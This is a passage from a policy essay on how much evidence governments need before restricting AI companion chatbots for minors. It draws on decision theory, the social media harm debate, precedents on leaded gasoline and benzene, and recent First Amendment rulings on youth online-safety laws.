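Public funding, which Howell and colleagues requested in 1926, is the simplest remedy. Needleman's study had federal support, which is why a federal office could review it. The cost need not be prohibitive. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for industry-funded late-stage drug trials, but an average of about £1.3 million for trials funded by Britain's public health research funder. A two-year companion trial with thousands of teenagers might cost more than that average, though it would not need a new drug. Public funding would not give researchers access to the logs, however.

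The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, addresses both problems. The EPA and the makers of cars and engines each pay about half of its core budget, but neither chooses the studies or approves the results. One committee of scientists selects the research and another reviews it. After two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, industry wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. The institute gave the data to an independent team, which largely confirmed the findings in 2000. A similar body could have checked Needleman's data without handing them to the lead industry, and one for AI companions could hold logs that neither competitors nor critics should see. But carmakers paid because American law required them to show that their new emission controls posed no unreasonable risk, and companion companies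 would probably need similar pressure to fund such a body.

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, so that researchers can't switch unnoticed to whichever outcome looks best. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large, federally funded trials of heart drugs and supplements. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. Preregistration works less well for technology companies, which, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note, can test designs in private and preregister the one that gives the answer they want. It would do more if it covered every large experiment on minors, including those the company never meant to publish.

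Compulsory disclosure can apply to funding or to findings. Journals already require scientists to declare their ties, but this works poorly when nobody checks, as the 42% figure shows. Duties to report findings are stronger but also hard to enforce. American chemical companies must tell the EPA promptly if they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk. In 2004 the agency accused DuPont of withholding such evidence about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, for about 20 years. DuPont settled for $16.5 million the following year. The EPA had learned of the evidence from a lawyer who was suing the company.

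A duty to report findings may also discourage companies from looking for harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe claims by four Meta employees that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to collect data on children using its virtual reality headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. Meta said that any deletions of data were meant to protect minors' privacy. A law that requires companies to report harm therefore needs to specify what they must measure.

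The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can order companies to provide information without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell parents. Regulators can use these orders to learn about unpublished studies without waiting for a lawsuit.

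The process can be slow, though. The commission sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff published their report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companions would appear in mid-2029, when a child who was 14 at the time of the companion orders would be about 18. The orders also cover only information that companies already have. A company that has never measured whether its users see less of their friends can truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

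## How sure to be before restricting a product

Good studies of AI companions will take years, so governments have to decide whether to restrict companions before anyone knows whether they cause slow-acting harm. Governments could restrict a harmless product and deprive people of its benefits, or permit a harmful one. How sure they should be before restricting a product depends on which mistake would be worse, and by how much.

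### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a product causes slow harm. Let *H* be the loss if a harmful product stays unrestricted, and *B* the benefit lost if a government restricts a harmless one. Permitting the product has an expected loss of *p* × *H*, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Restricting is therefore better when

p > B / (B + H)

If a harmful product also does some good, *H* is the harm that remains after subtracting that good.

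| Stakes | Restrict when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| B is 19 times H | 95% |
| B equals H | 50% |
| H is 3 times B | 25% |
| H is 9 times B | 10% |

Anyone who wants to be 95% sure that a product is harmful before restricting it is in effect assuming that losing a harmless product would be 19 times as bad as keeping a harmful one. That may be true of a cancer drug with no substitute, but it is hard to believe of a chatbot that might leave children with fewer friends.

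The 5% limit on false alarms that scientists use doesn't measure how likely a product is to be harmful.

Two people can also agree about the evidence and disagree about what to do. In the earlier example, someone who began by thinking it equally likely that companions raise loneliness or have no effect would put the probability of harm at 43% after a small trial found nothing, and at 17% after a larger one. If the harm would be as bad as the lost benefit, the threshold for restriction is 50%, so companions should stay unrestricted after either trial. If the harm would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, so they should be restricted after either trial.

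Nobody can measure *p*, *B* or *H* for AI companions with any precision, but the rule is still useful because it makes people state their assumptions about all three.

### What waiting changes

Governments can revisit a decision. If a good study will settle the question in a year, the government only has to choose a policy for that year. If harm and benefit both build up evenly and stop when the policy changes, the shorter period reduces both by the same proportion, so the threshold for restricting the product stays the same. The threshold changes when wrongly allowing the product is harder to undo than wrongly restricting it, or the reverse.

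For example, suppose a year without harmless companions would deprive children of 1 unit of benefit, while a year with harmful ones would do 1 unit of harm at the time and 3 units of permanent damage. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If instead the harm would fade once children stopped using companions, but a restriction would stay in force for five years whatever the study found, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 1), or about 83%. A restriction that expires unless lawmakers renew it therefore needs less evidence than one that is hard to repeal.

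Critics of AI companions think the harm from allowing them would be harder to undo than the harm from restricting them. AJ Ernst, a former teacher, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI firms should have to prove their products are safe for kids* that what doesn't form in childhood may never form. This is plausible for some abilities, but Ernst gives no evidence that making friends is one of them. A restriction could also do lasting damage, for instance to a teenager who loses the only place where they talk about their depression.

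Products can also become hard to withdraw. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch write in their newsletter, After Babel, that social media is now so much a part of children's lives that removing it has proved very difficult, but that companions are still new enough to avoid this. That may not last long. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that young people's use of chatbots for mental health advice grew by more than 40% in a single year. As more people use a product, wrongly restricting it and wrongly allowing it both do more harm, but late restrictions also become harder to carry out.

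A study due soon is a reason to wait only if it can answer the question, and a four-week trial of adults can't. Sometimes a restriction can produce the evidence. In June 2026 the British government announced a ban on social media for under-16s and a minimum age of 18 for romantic chatbots. Holly Bear, a mental health researcher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children* (2026), thinks a blanket ban goes further than the evidence supports. But she sees a planned evaluation, led by the health charity Wellcome, as a chance to learn who gains and who loses. She wants the government to design the policy so that researchers can test it as it takes effect.

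Governments can also choose measures short of a ban. Suppose the stakes are equal, and a limit on certain features would prevent half of the harm while losing a tenth of the benefit. The limit is better than doing nothing when the probability of harm exceeds 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. A full ban is better than the limit only when the probability exceeds 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. Between those figures, the limit is best.

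Some partial measures have almost no downside, such as a rule against chatbots that plead with children not to leave. Madeline Reinecke, another of the Oxford researchers, wants the government to restrict humanlike and engagement-maximizing features for under-16s, whether or not the chatbot is romantic. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to Virginia's legislature by the state's Division of Legislative Services, similarly recommends regulating design features rather than content and reviewing each law's effects after it passes.

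### The case for acting early

The best-known official case for precaution is the U.S. Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*. It said the government could not yet conclude that social media was "sufficiently safe" for children, though it did not claim that anyone had proved it harmful to children in general. The advisory argues that children don't have "the luxury of waiting years" for the full answer. It proposes a "safety-first approach," in which protections apply until rigorous evidence and independent evaluation show that a product is safe, as with toys, cars and medicines.

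A toy maker knows which tests a toy must pass, and a carmaker knows the speed of the crash test, but nobody had defined a test that a social media company could pass. J. F. Cole complained that critics of leaded gasoline never said what would count as proof of safety, and the same complaint applies here. The measures the Surgeon General proposed were milder than the principle. They included limits on features that maximize time online, better data sharing with researchers, and stronger enforcement of minimum ages. Most of these would take little away from children, so they are easy to justify even if the probability of harm is modest.

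In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that wrongly judging social media unsafe would do little harm, mainly because children would just have to wait until about 16 to open accounts. They argue that the harm from wrongly judging it safe would be "catastrophically high". They therefore ask readers to use the civil standard of proof instead of the criminal one.

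Their reasoning supports a lower standard than the one they ask for. A 50% threshold is right when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, as they say when explaining why civil courts use it. If failing to restrict a harmful product would be catastrophic and restricting a safe one would do little harm, the threshold should be far below 50%.

Their low estimate of the lost benefit is more questionable. They cite a Pew survey in which 74% of American teenagers said that social media connected them more closely to their friends' lives. They set such benefits aside, arguing that teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. Reported benefits don't show that a product is safe, but they should still count as part of *B*.

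Haidt and Rausch have a better argument that the benefit is smaller than it looks. In a study led by Leonardo Bursztyn, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked what they would want if most other students on campus also gave up the apps, their average answer fell below zero, meaning they would have paid to have most of the campus, themselves included, stop. Many apparently used the apps because others did. This argument is weaker for AI companions, because a teenager can stop using one without missing what classmates are posting. A restriction would more often take away something the teenager wants for its own sake.

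The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025), a research group, applied similar reasoning to companions. It judged the evidence weak, the potential benefits significant and the risks high, and concluded that companies should have to "prove then scale." High risks lower the certainty needed to justify a restriction, but significant benefits raise it, so the conclusion depends on how the two compare.

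### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle can't settle such questions. In its strongest form, the principle requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that this version "leads in no direction at all," because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Applied to AI companions, a strict version would forbid both leaving them on sale, since they might harm children, and withdrawing them, since some children might lose help they need.

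This is a good objection to any rule that counts only one of the mistakes, including the Kehoe rule. But it doesn't show that precaution is wrong in a particular case. Sunstein agrees that spending heavily to guard against a small chance of complete disaster can make sense. In a later article he recommends balancing costs against benefits, which the decision rule above does in a simple way. When the possible harm is much larger than the benefit, this balancing favors acting on weak evidence.

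Weighing a product's risks against its benefits also requires evidence of the benefits. LITFL's *Precautionary Principle and the Kehoe Principle*, a teaching page for doctors, notes that claims of benefit carry a burden of proof just as claims of risk do.

### The dispute over social media

Social media is the closest recent precedent for AI companions, and researchers still disagree about how much it harms teenagers. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026) sets out Haidt and Rausch's evidence:

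- In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, depression was about twice as common among those on social media for at least five hours a day as among those on it for under an hour.
- A pooled analysis of 32 experiments found that people who cut their use had fewer symptoms such as depression and anxiety, though most of the experiments lasted only a week or two.
- In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, young people's mental health worsened as high-speed internet spread.

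Each kind of evidence has a weakness. The correlations may arise partly because depressed teenagers use social media more. In the experiments, the participants were mostly young adults and knew whether they had cut their use, which was also a flaw in Meta's Project Mercury. High-speed internet brought games, video and much else along with social media, so its effects may not come from social media alone. Because these weaknesses differ, the combined evidence is stronger than any one part, and it makes at least some harm to heavy users fairly likely.

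Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, reads the research differently in *The great rewiring* (2024), her *Nature* review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations." Studies that followed people over time suggested that teenagers who already had problems used social media more, or differently. She also cited an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between well-being and the spread of social media.

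Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* describes a 2026 talk in which Odgers argued that no study had tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health. She predicted that bans would push children toward less regulated parts of the internet. *H* should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent, and if she is right, a ban would prevent less than its supporters expect. Platformer's writer accepted that the data were mixed but was disappointed that she said little about direct harms, such as strangers exploiting children.

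Part of the disagreement comes from experiments that don't test the claim in dispute. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that these experiments typically measure what happens when one person quits social media for a few weeks while everyone else keeps using it. Haidt's claim is about what happened when a whole generation joined and stayed for years. A girl who quits alone may be left out of her friends' plans, and she still lives among classmates whose habits social media has changed. Small effects in these experiments are therefore weak evidence against Haidt's claim, though they don't support it either.

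Felton recommends randomly assigning whole groups, and suggests this could also help measure the effects of widespread access to generative AI. A government could, for example, limit companions in randomly chosen school districts a year before the rest. Researchers could then compare districts and detect effects on children who had never used a companion.

The dispute also shows that requiring near-certainty could delay a restriction for years. Haidt and Rausch have been arguing with other researchers for seven years, and neither side has persuaded the other. If experts on AI companions also disagree for seven years, today's 14-year-olds will be adults before the question is settled.

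Odgers and Haidt are closer on policy than on science. Odgers sees no evidence that social media is driving an epidemic of mental illness, but she thinks platforms need "considerable reforms," including stricter moderation and designs that take users' ages into account. She objects mainly to age-based bans, which burden users more. Someone who thinks harm is possible but unlikely would reach roughly the same position by applying the decision rule.

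### How often alarms turn out to be false

If most past alarms were false, a new one should worry people less. Two researchers reviewed this record in a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report on early warnings. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Their full list sorts the cases as follows:

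| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Still undecided | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| One risk had to be traded against another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The popular summary, "four out of 88", makes false alarms look rarer than the review can show. The researchers settled 32 cases as either real or false, and four of those, or one in eight, were false. If all 32 undecided cases eventually proved harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, or more than half. The sample came from the critics' own lists, which should contain an unusually high share of false alarms. The low number therefore suggests that critics had exaggerated, but it isn't a false-alarm rate for regulation in general.

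Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are much rarer than missed dangers, although they counted the two differently. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their definition of a false alarm leaves out some harmful ones. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led some British parents not to vaccinate their children, but the review doesn't count it as a false alarm because regulators never acted on it.

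The four genuine false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, a decision to plant more corn in case a crop disease returned, and a mass vaccination against swine flu. The vaccination was the most harmful. In 1976 American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. The vaccination illustrates Sunstein's point that precaution carries risks of its own. Consumers lost little from the limits on food irradiation, because better hygiene could achieve much the same result.

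None of the 88 cases concerned what children read, watch or play, where alarms have been frequent. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, compares fears of chatbot "addiction" with decades of similar fears about television, video games and social media. In 2011, the US Supreme Court found California's evidence about violent video games too weak to justify restricting their sale to minors. Rausch told Fortune that skepticism is justified but that this time "really is different."

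People who raised earlier alarms presumably thought so too, which is a reason to start with a lower probability of harm. How much lower depends on how similar the products are. AI companions can remember what a child tells them and television programs couldn't, so television's record is only a loose guide. ITIF also lists the earlier fears without showing that they were all mistaken.

### How the stakes differ from those of lead

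Lead does the body no good at any dose, so leaded gasoline only harmed the children who breathed the exhaust, while drivers and companies got the benefits. But AI companions offer benefits to the same children they might harm, including short-term relief from loneliness. ITIF stresses that the companions are available at any hour, including when a friend is asleep or a parent doesn't know what to say, and that much of rural America is short of mental health professionals.

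This difference weakens the case for precaution. It raises *B*. It also lowers *p*, because scientists in 1925 already knew lead was a poison and were arguing over the dose, while nobody knows whether companions harm the average child. But the size of the benefit is also uncertain, since it depends on what a child would do without a companion.

ITIF's second main argument is that chatbots are "not all the same." Every brand of alcohol or tobacco is harmful because it contains the same dangerous compounds, as was every brand of leaded gasoline. But one chatbot may refer a distressed teenager to a counselor while another may respond with pleas to stay online.

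The differences between chatbots are a good reason not to ban them all for minors, since a ban would remove harmless ones along with harmful ones. But a reassuring trial of one chatbot is little evidence that another is safe, so these differences don't justify leaving them all unrestricted. The company that built a chatbot is best placed to test it. Rules that judge each product or feature separately therefore suit a market where products differ.

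People choose to use AI companions, whereas they could not avoid breathing lead. For adults, that choice is a strong reason to be cautious about restrictions, because they can weigh their own interests and stop using a chatbot they dislike. The argument is much weaker for a 14-year-old. Nobody can weigh a harm that takes years to appear, and the children most drawn to warm chatbots seem to be those who are already struggling. The argument also doesn't cover classmates who lose a friend's company to a chatbot, since they didn't choose that loss.

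ITIF would rely on parents instead, with controls that let them set time limits or restrict flattery. Such controls cost little and suit families with different needs. But parents can't see slow harm any better than researchers can, and the parents of many children at greatest risk may never use the controls.

ITIF also defends flattery on the grounds that users prefer flattering chatbots, citing a study in *Science* that found they do so even when the advice is bad. But users' preference is a poor measure of benefit, since some people in the British trial came to want their chatbot more while liking it less.

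Companies can also redesign companions, which strengthens the case for acting early. A chatbot company can remove a manipulative feature and keep the rest, whereas the Ethyl Corporation could not take the lead out of its additive, because the lead was what stopped engine knock. Bernstein therefore regards proposed bans on companions for minors as recalls, which keep a product off the market only until its maker has fixed it. If a company could fix its companion within months, a mistaken restriction would do much less harm than a permanent ban.

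Redesign works less well if the same feature produces both the benefit and the harm. Warmth might be such a feature, since it makes a chatbot both comforting and hard to give up. But in the British trial, warm chatbots made adults more attached without noticeably improving their well-being over a month. If the same is true of teenagers, which nobody has tested, they would lose little from a limit on warmth, and a government would need much less evidence to justify that limit than a ban.

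## How much proof courts ask of regulators

A government that restricts a product may have to defend the decision in court. Judges then decide whether the government had the kind and amount of evidence the law requires, not whether the restriction was wise. That requirement can depend on a single phrase, such as "will endanger" in the case of leaded gasoline.

### The case over leaded gasoline

In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the EPA restrict or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare," a power the Surgeon General had lacked in 1925. The EPA proposed limits on lead in 1972, but after reviewing the comments it concluded that nobody could identify the exact amount of lead in the air that was dangerous. It then argued that gasoline added significantly to the lead people already absorbed from food, paint and other sources. On November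 28, 1973, a month after a court had ordered it to decide, the EPA issued a rule requiring refiners to cut lead in steps over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon.

The Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and other companies sued. In December 1974 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the rule aside two to one, holding that the EPA had misread the statute and lacked the evidence. All nine of the court's judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four on March 19, 1976, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote the majority opinion.

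The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Wright replied that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law against danger lets a regulator act before harm occurs. He contrasted this with another section of the same act, which required the EPA to find that a pollutant "has an adverse effect" on health before setting national air standards. Those words did require actual harm, which Wright thought was reasonable because the finding imposed costly duties on every state.

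Ethyl also argued that the harm must at least be probable. Wright refused to set a fixed probability, because a small chance of a grave harm can be as dangerous as a large chance of a mild one. The decision rule in the previous section also weighs probability against severity. Wright cited a 1975 case in which another appeals court told a mining company to stop dumping asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior. The court gave the company a reasonable time to stop because it was unproved that swallowing the fibers caused cancer. The EPA had likewise chosen to reduce lead in gasoline gradually rather than ban it immediately.

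Wright also explained why the EPA couldn't wait for certainty. Lead's feared effects might take a lifetime to appear, everyone was exposed, the lead came from many sources, and researchers could not ethically poison volunteers to get answers sooner. He held that the EPA could therefore draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and relationships that scientists suspected but had not fully established, though it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses."

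The companies' last argument about the statute was that lead from gasoline had to be dangerous by itself before the EPA could regulate it. Wright imagined a person with 30 micrograms of lead in their blood from air and 30 from food. The total of 60 would be a definite threat to health, but neither source would be dangerous alone, so on the companies' reading the EPA could never regulate either one. The same problem would arise with AI companions, since loneliness has many causes. A law that covered only companions that harm children without any other cause might not cover any companions.

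### The evidence the EPA had

The companies conceded that large amounts of lead are poisonous, that more than 250,000 tons of it went into additives each year, and that people absorb some lead from the air. They disputed how much of this lead reached people's blood and whether it did any harm there.

The EPA treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a sign of danger. The companies agreed that 80 indicated poisoning but said scientists were uncertain about 40. They also relied on a study of seven cities that found very few adults above 40. The agency thought that study had serious flaws and gave more weight to studies of people who worked near traffic, such as police officers, mail carriers and parking attendants. The companies did not dispute that as many as a quarter of preschool children in substandard housing may have been above 40.

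The EPA used three kinds of evidence to show that lead in the air reached the blood. It calculated how much lead a typical adult would absorb from city air. It compared people within the same city or neighborhood, whose diets were more alike. And it cited two laboratory experiments that had accounted for lead in food and whose results were close to the calculated amounts.

The evidence about children was thinner. Lead in city dust averaged 1,636 parts per million in residential areas and 2,413 in commercial areas, compared with a usual range of 2 to 200. About half of children between one and three eat things that aren't food, including dust. The EPA inferred that children were swallowing lead from car exhaust, and Wright accepted this as a reasonable hypothesis.

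None of this proved that gasoline had made anyone ill. Wright wrote that scientific evidence is cumulative, so many suggestive studies can together support a conclusion that none of them could support alone. The court required only that the decision have a rational basis in the evidence, and Wright added that under this test it might well have upheld a decision *not* to regulate lead. The ruling therefore allowed an agency to act on incomplete evidence but did not require it to.

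Judge Malcolm Wilkey dissented, joined by two colleagues, and a fourth judge dissented separately. Wilkey argued that the only convincing proof of a future danger is harm that has already happened. He reasoned that Americans had been burning leaded gasoline for about fifty years, so if the exhaust was harmful, the EPA should have been able to show whom it had harmed.

Lead works slowly, so this argument is weaker than it would be for a fast-acting poison. As Wright pointed out, emissions had been near their 1970s level for only 15 to 20 years. The harm Wilkey wanted proved probably existed already, and Needleman's study of baby teeth, under way when the court ruled, found signs of it three years later. The companies thought the EPA's danger level was too speculative, but it was more than ten times the blood lead level at which the CDC now flags a child.

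Wilkey and the other dissenters still had reason to worry that the majority left judges so little to check. If an agency may rely on suspected relationships and courts uphold any rational judgment it makes, it could restrict many harmless products. An agency relying on today's evidence about AI companions would have much weaker grounds for suspicion than the EPA had.

### Two later limits on agencies

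The Supreme Court declined to review the Ethyl ruling, which opened the way to a phase-out of leaded gasoline that finished in the 1990s. But in 1980 the Court demanded more proof from the federal workplace safety agency, which had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, but the evidence came mostly from workers exposed to far more than 10 parts per million. The agency assumed that no level was safe and chose the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

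In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's stricter limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that the agency first had to show that exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer would clearly be insignificant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant. He did not require precise figures, and he allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions when interpreting its data.

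The benzene case concerned a different statute, so it did not overturn the Ethyl ruling, and the EPA had found a "significant risk" from lead anyway. But an agency working under a law like the one in the benzene case could not assume that any exposure was harmful. Applied to AI companions, that standard would require some estimate of how much more common serious loneliness is among children who use them, and no study has produced one.

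The second limit came in 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. They now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. The Ethyl case predated that practice, but its majority also held that the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger" deserved "great deference" (D.C. Circuit).

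The same judges might well rule the same way today, because Wright also thought the EPA's interpretation was correct. Congress agreed with him in 1977, when it changed the test to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Judges still defer to agencies on many questions of fact. The 2024 ruling matters more when an agency applies an old, general law to a new product, as the Federal Trade Commission might do with AI companions. Lawmakers who want regulators to act on early evidence now have more reason to say so in the statute.

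### Free speech and the burden of proof

Unlike leaded gasoline, AI companions produce words, so companies can argue that a restriction violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. At an early stage of a case against Character.AI in 2025, a federal judge declined to hold that it does. If the output is protected, or if users have a right to receive it, the amount of proof regulators need depends on which of three tests a court applies.

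| Test | When courts usually apply it | What the law needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law does not burden speech or another fundamental right | Any reasonable ground |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech, but not because of its content | An important purpose, without burdening much more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | The law singles out speech because of its content | A compelling purpose and the least restrictive means of achieving it |

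Under the two stricter tests, the government has the burden of proof. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how heavy that burden can be. California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. It admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm, but argued that lawmakers could predict harm from competing studies. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and held that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, ambiguous evidence was not enough. The Ethyl majority, by contrast, had accepted inconclusive studies as grounds for a restriction.

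In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied a looser test, intermediate scrutiny, and upheld a Texas law requiring websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. The Court reasoned that states may already keep such material from minors and that the burden on adults was incidental. Texas did not have to prove with studies that the material harms children. A law requiring age checks for chatbots that offer sexual role-play would probably face the same test. But most of what an AI companion tells a 14-year-old isn't sexual, and minors have a right to hear most other speech.

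### Ohio's law on social media

Ohio requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, challenged the law. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the state in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*.

Judge Eric Clay found that the law survived strict scrutiny. He acknowledged that most of the evidence linking social media to poor mental health showed only correlation. But he thought it was stronger than California's evidence about games, which showed at best tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. He wrote that the link between social media and minors' well-being was "neither novel nor implausible," and he considered that sufficient.

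That is a much lower standard than proof of a direct causal link. Clay also faulted NetChoice for offering no evidence that other media cause similar harm, which comes close to shifting the burden of proof to the challenger. His better argument was that doubts about Ohio's studies would at most justify a trial. The two sides had agreed not to use expert testimony, so nobody had cross-examined a scientist about the evidence.

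Clay was alone in his view of the evidence. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not shown how the law applied across all the sites it covered, without deciding whether it passed strict scrutiny. Judge Kevin Ritz thought the law failed strict scrutiny, although he did not doubt that unrestricted social media can harm minors. He objected that a parent has to consent only once, after which the child can use the site without further oversight, and he couldn't see how this would prevent depression or lost sleep. So a state can prove harm and still lose, because it must also show that its remedy fits the harm.

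Critics have attacked the ruling on similar grounds. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of articles on the website Techdirt, object that Clay relied on the Surgeon General's advisory even though it contains no proof of causation. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, wants a higher court to overturn the ruling. According to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026), NetChoice is preparing to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. If the Court takes it, the justices could settle whether *Brown* still requires a causal link.

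### What happens while a case is pending

Cases like these take years, and judges decide whether the law applies in the meantime mainly by asking which side is likely to win. They also treat even a brief loss of free speech as an injury that can't be repaired later, a principle the Fifth Circuit repeated in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026). They don't presume the same about slow harm to children, because the two sides usually dispute whether that harm exists.

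Virginia's law set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and a judge suspended it on February 27, according to *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (Kalau, 2026). Lower courts kept Ohio from enforcing its law from January 2024 until at least the appeal in June 2026. A child who was 13 at the start was 15 by then. During that time, Ohio children lived under something very like a proof-of-harm rule, although their legislature had voted against such a rule.

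The Supreme Court has sometimes let a state enforce a law while it is being challenged in court. It did so in August 2025 for a Mississippi law on age checks and parental consent (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). In July 2026 it did the same for a Texas law that requires minors to have a parent's permission to download most apps (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). The Texas law presumably covers companion apps. Neither order settles whether the law is constitutional. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed to let Mississippi enforce its law even though he wrote that it probably violated the First Amendment.

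### Rules about design and rules about content

States may need less proof if they regulate how a product works instead of what it expresses. A feature such as a timer may express nothing, and a reasonable ground for regulating it could then be enough. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that affect all kinds of speech equally, and under that standard judges give more weight to predictions lawmakers make from mixed evidence.

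Social media companies dispute that design and content can be separated in this way. Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that the three companies sued in November 2026 to block a California law that bars platforms from giving under-16s features such as personalized feeds. They argue that the ban violates the First Amendment. Clay ruled for Ohio, but his opinion gives them some support. He accepted that platforms make protected editorial choices when they select what users see, and that the tools they use for this are among the features that seem to harm children.

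Other rulings give states little reason to expect that a design rule will be easy to defend. Virginia's time limit applied regardless of topic or opinion, yet the judge asked whether the state had less restrictive alternatives, as courts do under strict scrutiny. In Nebraska, a judge blocked age checks and parental consent but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The dashboard leaves children free to speak and read, although it may make some of them more guarded.

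Courts can also block laws that require warnings. A Colorado law required social media companies to tell minors how their products affect health. *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a judge blocked this requirement as unlikely to survive strict scrutiny. Courts are usually more lenient when a government makes sellers disclose plain, undisputed facts. A notice that a chatbot is not a person fits that description, but a notice that it may make children lonelier doesn't, at least until there is better evidence.

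The line between design and content is harder to draw for chatbots, because much of their design is how they talk. A limit on session length or late-night notifications is clearly about design. California enacted limits on chatbot sessions in September 2026 (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A ban on chatbots that beg a child not to leave is a rule about words, though a state could defend it as a rule against deceiving customers. A limit on warmth is even harder to defend, because it would regulate the tone of every reply.

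In the British trial, a warmer style made adults more attached, while long-term memory made no difference to their emotional or social health. The evidence therefore better supports regulating warmth, but a state that did so would invite strict scrutiny. A rule on memory might face an easier test, because a state could restrict memory without touching the tone of a reply, but there would be little evidence that the rule did any good.

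Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. The Fifth Circuit blocked a Texas requirement that platforms filter harmful material for minors because it conflicted with this law, so the judges did not need to decide whether the requirement was constitutional. Section 230 probably protects chatbot companies less than social media companies, because an AI companion's replies come from the company's own model. But that also makes it easier for the company to call the replies its own speech.

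## Laws that make the seller show safety first

Most laws leave the burden of proof with the government, so regulators have to defend their evidence in court. A legislature can put the burden on the seller instead, as the United States has done for drugs and new tobacco products and the European Union has done for most industrial chemicals. Congress banned some chemicals in toys first and had experts review the evidence afterwards. These laws differ most in what happens when data are missing, as they usually are for slow-acting harms.

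| Law | What triggers the duty | What the seller submits | Who judges | If data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
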